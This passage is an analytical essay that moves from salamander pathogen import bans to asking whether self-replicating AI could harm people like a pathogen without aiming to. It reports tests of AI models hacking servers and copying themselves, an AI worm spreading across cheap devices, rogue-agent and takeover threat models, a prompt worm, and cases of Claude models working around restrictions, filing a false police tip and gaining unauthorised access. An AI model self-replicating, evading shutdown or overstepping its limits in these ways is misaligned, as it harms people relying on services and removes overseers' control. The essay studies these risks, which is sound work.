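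The scientists suspect that the pathogen came from another continent. The United States had banned imports of the whole fire salamander genus almost ten years earlier, so the pathogen may have come with smuggled animals, with another species or in soil. It could also have been in American collections since before the ban. A ban on one group of animals can keep out some unknown pathogens along with the known one, but it doesn't stop pathogens that arrive by other routes.

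Rules that cover a whole import route are the best answer to unknown pathogens. Heating a pallet kills most organisms in the wood whether or not anyone has named them, and growing plants from tissue cultures in sterile containers avoids importing soil. Canada's ban on importing all salamanders follows the same logic. World Trade Organization rules make such measures harder to adopt because they generally require countries to base plant and animal health restrictions on a scientific assessment of risk. Countries may act provisionally when the evidence is incomplete, but they are then supposed to look for more.

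### Cost and proportionality

The Wildlife Society's *Q&A* with a researcher who studies traders' views explains that import bans are largely unpopular in the pet trade. The Fish and Wildlife Service received 280 public comments on the 2016 rule, and many of the objections were reasonable. Breeders pointed out that nobody had found Bsal in the country and that the rule treated an animal bred for generations in Ohio like one caught in a Chinese stream. They also argued that the most vulnerable species would die within about a month of infection, before anyone could sell them.

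The agency had underestimated how many people the rule would affect. It counted at least 338 domestically bred salamanders a year that might cross state lines, but the hobbyists' website Caudata.org surveyed 797 people who together shipped 25,649 a year. The survey data did not show the species, so the rule may not have covered all of these animals. The 2017 court decision then removed most of this burden by allowing shipments between the continental states.

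Traders mainly proposed letting in animals with a health certificate instead. The United States already does this for salmon, and keeping salamanders at 25 °C for ten days can clear Bsal. The agency replied that tests can miss infections, some species do not tolerate the heat, and not every exporting country could run a reliable programme. It added that some species can carry the fungus without dying, so an animal that looks healthy may still be infected. These are good reasons for a ban in 2016 but weaker reasons for a permanent one, because tests and treatments can improve, and the agency accepts that certification might become possible.

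The strongest argument for acting early is that a government can lift an unnecessary ban within months, but nobody knows how to remove Bsal from a large wild population. *Scientific and technical assistance concerning the survival, establishment and spread*, an assessment for the EU, treats restrictions on moving salamanders as the main way to keep the fungus out of new areas.

A rough calculation helps to judge whether the cost is proportionate. The agency's original upper estimate was $3.8 million. If the ban costs that much every year and lowers the annual chance of an invasion by five percentage points, it is worthwhile if avoiding an invasion is worth more than

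$3.8 million / 0.05 = $76 million.

That seems a modest price for stopping a disease that might eliminate dozens of species. If the ban lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, the figure rises to $760 million and the case for the ban is less obvious. The same reasoning would not justify banning every import that might carry a pathogen, because the costs add up and most shipments are harmless.

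Some American businesses are trying certification themselves. Böning and colleagues report that customers said they would pay 75% more for amphibians free of Bsal and other pathogens, though people often overstate what they would pay. A new non-profit, the Healthy Trade Institute, is launching a certificate for pet amphibians. The certificate could reduce the spread of known diseases through shops and collections that no import ban reaches. But the salamanders that fell ill in November 2025 would have qualified for a certificate based on tests for Bsal, Bd and ranavirus, at least until they looked sick.

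## Could self-replicating AI harm people as a pathogen does, without aiming to?

Self-replicating AI could harm people without aiming to, at least by disrupting services they rely on. Such an AI can set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Researchers have demonstrated this copying on test networks, and in 1988 a much simpler self-copying program disabled thousands of computers, though its author apparently never meant it to. The comparison with pathogens is weaker evidence that a self-replicating AI could kill people on a large scale, and it gives very little reason to expect human extinction.

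### The argument and its relatives

The argument has three steps:

1. A system that makes working copies of itself can become common simply because it copies well.
2. Spreading uses up resources and alters the places the system reaches, so it can do damage that nothing in the system aims at.
3. Showing that a system has no hostile aim therefore does not show that it is safe to let it spread.

It follows from the first two steps that a self-replicating AI could harm people without aiming to, but not how likely or how large the damage would be. Avian malaria shows that both premises can be true of something that spreads, since the parasite gained nothing from the honeycreepers' deaths. But most microbes that reach a new region probably do little harm, and the argument doesn't establish whether a particular AI system would resemble those microbes or the avian malaria parasite.

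In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a well-known paper with a related argument, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. "Selfish behavior does not require malevolent intentions," Hendrycks writes, giving the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and the parasite inside it. Hendrycks's argument is broader than the three steps above, as it also covers systems that spread because customers like them. Hendrycks also predicts that AI systems will become more deceptive and power-seeking over time, whereas the three steps would apply even to a system that never changed.

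METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered AI agents operating outside human control in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, such agents might acquire resources, evade shutdown and grow until they could do the work of millions of people. METR thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden groups of them. Even so, it gave a test threshold specific to this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. These agents could harm people without aiming to, but they would seek resources deliberately, so they are only a partial example of untargeted harm.

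*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closest to the second step. It lists uncontrolled spread, excessive resource use and disruption of critical services among the dangers of self-replication, especially if an agent ignores limits on resources or copying.

Some researchers have studied text that spreads between AI systems without the systems themselves spreading. Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm, consisted of prompts that made AI email assistants pass the same prompts on. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described chatbot personas that encouraged users to post text online that could bring out a similar persona in other people's conversations.

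The comparison with epidemics in frogs, birds and bats is an inference from the biology, not a claim by any of these authors.

### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the early internet. Some say he wanted to measure the size of the network, while the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said he wanted to expose weak security. The worm contained no instructions to delete files or damage machines, and the court said he had designed it to use little computing time.

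Morris had tried to prevent the worm from filling up any one computer. A newly arrived copy asked whether the computer already had the worm. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it always answer yes, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the question would come up. If copies elsewhere contacted an infected machine 70 times, it would end up with about

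1 + 70/7 = 11 copies.

Copies of the worm accumulated until machines slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this is little more than a guess. Each copy did almost no damage, but the number of copies on each machine (the infection intensity, in Råberg's terms for parasites) was far higher than Morris had planned.

The worm is good evidence for the first two steps of the argument. It spread because it copied well, and the copying itself did the damage. It is much weaker evidence about lasting harm, because programmers worked out within about a day how to stop it, it could not find a new way into a repaired machine, and few essential services depended on the internet in 1988.

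### What AI systems can do in tests

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and the software needed to run them has copied the model. To replicate without help, an AI system has to find another computer it can use, install itself there and keep running. The copy must be able to do the same.

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tested these abilities separately. The best model tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

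*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test that the non-profit Palisade Research had completed by May 2026. It used three Qwen models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Each model broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of itself, and the copies then did the same to new targets. The researchers had planted the servers' security flaws (Euronews, 2026), so the test showed that a chain of copies is possible but not how far one would get on well-defended networks.

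The team also tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could break in and install a Qwen model, and it succeeded 81% of the time. Because Claude was spreading another model rather than copying itself, it acted more like a vector, such as the mosquito that carries malaria between birds. A powerful model that never leaves its company's computers could therefore still help a smaller one spread.

The most recent results, from experiments at Anthropic, suggest that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). One model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got AI software running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

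*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In one, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In the other, the researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

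Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good objections to any claim that an AI model will start spreading by itself or get past real defences. They matter less for untargeted harm, because a replicator can do unintended damage whether or not somebody started it deliberately. Morris launched his worm on purpose, and people carried chytrid fungus across oceans.

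Even an unreliable worm can spread if it makes enough attempts. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack in another test at about 37%. Suppose that a copy makes five independent attempts before somebody removes it. It then leaves an average of

5 × 0.37 = 1.85 new copies,

which is above 1, so the number of copies grows. At a success rate of 1%, each copy would need more than 100 attempts, and a program that makes so many is easier to notice. The success rate against ordinary, partly protected computers is therefore one of the most useful figures researchers could measure, and a test network full of planted flaws can't supply it.

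### Side effects without replication

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is evidence about damage without an aim, although none of the actions it describes is self-replication. It groups what Claude models did into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
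- working around a restriction to reach data protected by a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool

Most of these are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around the obstacle when it should stop.

In the clearest case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The task had nothing to do with the police or the victim. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of the submission nearly 12 weeks later, when Anthropic told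 them.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. One false report to a public body does almost no damage, but identical copies of a model share the same faults, so many copies could send many false reports. At an invented rate of one false report per copy every 100 days, 10,000 copies would send 100 a day, though spam filters would probably catch many of them.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports more serious incidents, in which several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. No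 model tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of what it had done.

The September assessment also shows where a pathogen is a poor comparison. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Mythos 5, was not in a simulation, then ran it again from there. It still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real-world harm had become more likely. Unlike a parasite, the model could recognise that it might cause harm, but this did not stop it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

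Replication can also be a means to an unrelated goal. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which AI agents with competing programming tasks used self-copying programs against one another.

### Computers as hosts, people as incidental hosts

Computers are the hosts in this comparison. People resemble incidental hosts, because the AI could harm them but would not need to infect them to spread.

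| Biological term | Counterpart for self-replicating AI | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | The model's weights and the software that runs them | A model may learn and plan |
| Host | A computer, or a group of computers sharing one copy | Owners can wipe and repair it |
| Reservoir host | Insecure devices that nobody maintains | They stop when the power fails |
| Incidental host | People who depend on infected computers or suffer an AI's side effects | People also run the power supply and can fight back |
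| Resistance | Security that keeps copies out | One repair can protect millions of devices |
| R0 | Average number of new installations from one copy | It depends on what defenders do |

A pathogen with a reservoir host can keep killing a species that is becoming rare, because the reservoir host remains a source of infection. Self-replicating AI could also keep spreading as more people came to harm, because nothing in the copying process would automatically slow it down. For example, a copy running on a television box in one city would keep spreading whether or not a hospital in another city lost its appointment system.

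Personas of the kind Lopez described spread through the people who post the text, which makes those people vectors. A persona that drove its users away from the internet would spread less, so it would depend on its carriers to some extent, as an ordinary parasite does.

Harm to people can slow the spread of a self-replicating AI, even if it spreads directly between computers, because people who notice the harm may look for its cause and remove it. In this respect people differ from the ʻiʻiwi, which might be an incidental host for malaria and cannot respond to deaths by draining the pools where mosquitoes breed. But this works only if somebody traces the harm to the AI. Amphibians had been disappearing for about two decades before biologists discovered the chytrid fungus. Similarly, a failing device or a wrong record could have many causes, and people might not suspect a self-copying program.

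### Learning, evolution and planning

Perhaps the most obvious objection to the comparison is that AI systems may plan. Earlier computer worms could use only the methods their programmers gave them. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could work out by itself how to use unfamiliar devices. It could therefore spread to far more kinds of computer than the Morris worm did, so planning can increase untargeted harm. Planning could also make a system more careful, as when some of Anthropic's models tried to stop their exercises.

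If an AI system planned to hurt people, we would have reason to worry about it without comparing it to a pathogen. The comparison is most useful for systems that plan how to finish a task or copy themselves but do not consider the people affected.

Hendrycks predicts that evolution will make AI systems more selfish. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, evolution requires that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI development as a whole to meet all three conditions, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful.

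A worm that copies its own weights perfectly does not meet the first condition. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) counts an AI agent copying its own weights file as self-replication but not Darwinian evolution, because every copy is the same. To study a process with room for variation, the researchers used very small models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model had to write out a "genome" for building a new model, including the new model's design, training program and training data. Today's large models are copied in a very different way.

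Perfect copies might still change their behaviour in a way that later copies inherit. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%, although the weights stayed the same. If notes differ between lines of copies, and better notes help a line spread, then the notes could meet all of Lewontin's conditions. This is an inference, because the experiment showed improvement over generations but did not show competition between lines of copies.

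Selection could favour milder replicators as well as harsher ones. A copy that uses all of a computer's memory slows it down, so the owner may replace the computer or have it repaired, while a copy that uses little memory can stay for years. The same trade-off can favour intermediate virulence in parasites. But it would only favour copies that do less damage to the computer, or damage that is harder to notice. Selection would act against copies that harm people elsewhere only if that harm led someone to remove them.

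### How well people could respond

The most important difference from the wildlife epidemics is that people can repair software, disconnect machines and share warnings within hours, whereas frogs cannot study a fungus or keep it out.

The speed of the spread helps to show how much people would have to do. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Suppose that it is three days. Growing from one infected device to about a million takes 20 doublings, or 60 days, so there should be time to respond if somebody notices early. The number of infected devices would grow by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, each day. To stop the growth, people would have to remove an extra

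1 − 1/1.26 = 21%

of infected copies every day. That would be easy if one company controlled all the devices, but it is hard if they belong to a million households.

Several things could slow the response. There is no central point to switch off. A cleaned device can be infected again if the security flaw remains, and makers of cheap devices often stop fixing flaws in products that are still in use. Security software that looks for known programs can miss a new one, much as import lists miss unidentified pathogens. The spread itself may also hinder the response. On the night the Morris worm spread, Morris and a friend arranged an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the appeals court found that the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late.

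People would also have advantages they never had against chytrid fungus. Network companies can block suspicious traffic to many devices at once, and websites can stop distributing a model that a worm downloads. Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents of their own, as white blood cells for the internet. This could work, but defensive agents that spread by themselves could do unintended damage. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm and installed security patches, but its traffic clogged many networks.

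A response to self-replicating AI would therefore probably limit the damage without removing every copy. Anthropic advises people to make computers harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). An AI replicator might then resemble Bd after its first epidemics, permanently present and harmful mainly to the most vulnerable.

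### Electricity and computing power

A virus particle is tiny and multiplies using its host's energy, whereas an AI model needs memory, processors and electricity, which somebody normally pays for. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* think this makes the danger less immediate. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and one expert considered self-replication currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos. The experts worry more about attackers who use AI than about AI spreading across the internet by itself.

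The size of a model makes a large difference. Sending 300 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes

300 × 8,000 / 100 = 24,000 seconds,

or nearly seven hours. A 26-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter is 13 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes. The smaller model is easier to hide, but it also makes more mistakes. As small models improve, a replicator can be both compact and capable, so this limit is likely to weaken with time.

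The research group CleverHans describes an AI-driven worm that acquires computing power "parasitically", by stealing it from the machines it infects. Copies on weak machines send their reasoning to stronger ones that the worm has already infected. The owners pay the electricity bills, much as a host supplies a parasite's food. But the worm then depends on the stronger machines, which are usually the ones their owners watch most closely. Removing those machines could disable many copies on weaker machines at once, as a wildlife disease might fade if managers could remove its main reservoir.

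Stolen household devices would support fewer working AI systems than the number of infections suggests. If one model needs 15 television boxes, a million boxes would run

1,000,000 / 15 ≈ 67,000 copies,

and slow ones. That is far below METR's scenario of agents equivalent to millions of people, for which they would need much more powerful hardware or much smaller models. It could still be enough to disrupt services, because the Morris worm disabled machines without any intelligence at all.

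### A large and widespread species

People would be much harder to wipe out than the species affected in most of these epidemics. The golden toad lived in about four square kilometres of forest, while the world's more than eight billion people are spread across every inhabited continent. Widespread species seldom die out from disease alone, and Scheele and colleagues found that chytrid fungus caused less severe declines in amphibians with large ranges.

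The formula for a species with a reservoir implies that a population shrinks only if extra deaths outnumber its natural increase. The world now has about 70 million more births than deaths each year, so side effects of self-replicating AI would have to kill more than 70 million people a year, which is more than now die from all causes, before the population began to fall toward extinction. This margin is shrinking as birth rates decline, and a disaster could reduce births too. But an unintended side effect that killed so many people year after year would be very hard to miss.

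Blight destroyed the American chestnut canopy within 50 years, even though the tree had a very large range. A large range protects a species when some places escape the disease, but self-replicating AI could spread through computer networks, which now connect nearly every country. Many devices also run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them at once.

Even so, the chestnut survived as hundreds of millions of sprouts. People would also have refuges, because the harm would reach them mainly through services that depend on computers. Communities that grow their own food and draw their own water would be less exposed, like honeycreepers in forests too cold for avian malaria. Many people there would still suffer if trade or medical supplies failed.

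### Disruption, mass harm and extinction

Disruption is a realistic danger. The Morris worm caused it without any destructive instructions, and AI systems can now complete the whole replication cycle on test networks with weak security. The main uncertainty is how well they would do against real defences. If small models still fail to spread across ordinary protected networks a year or two after they match GLM-5.2, the danger is smaller than Zhou and Freeman suggest.

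Mass harm is possible, but the evidence is much weaker. Many people would die only if essential services such as hospitals, electricity or water failed for a long time or in many places at once. WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world in 2017 and demanded payment, is a partial precedent. Its makers apparently did not single out hospitals, yet Britain's National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments in England. A security researcher found a way to stop the worm the day it broke out. An AI worm that kept finding new routes might be harder to stop, but none of the replication tests measured harm to people. We would learn more about this danger by testing whether hospitals and power companies can work without their networks than by demonstrating copying again.

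The comparison with pathogens gives little support to the idea that self-replicating AI could cause human extinction without aiming to. People currently keep the electricity running, so if the AI damaged society badly enough, the power would fail and the copies would stop while many people were still alive.

That protection would disappear if AI systems could run power stations and make their own computers. They could then survive without people and might resist attempts to shut them down. This would take planning far beyond any microbe, so arguments about the danger of such systems, including Hendrycks's warning that humanity could lose control of its future, can't rely on the analogy to disease. The systems could still destroy people without aiming to, by taking the land and energy that people need. The closest biological comparison would then be habitat loss, which has endangered far more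 species than disease has.
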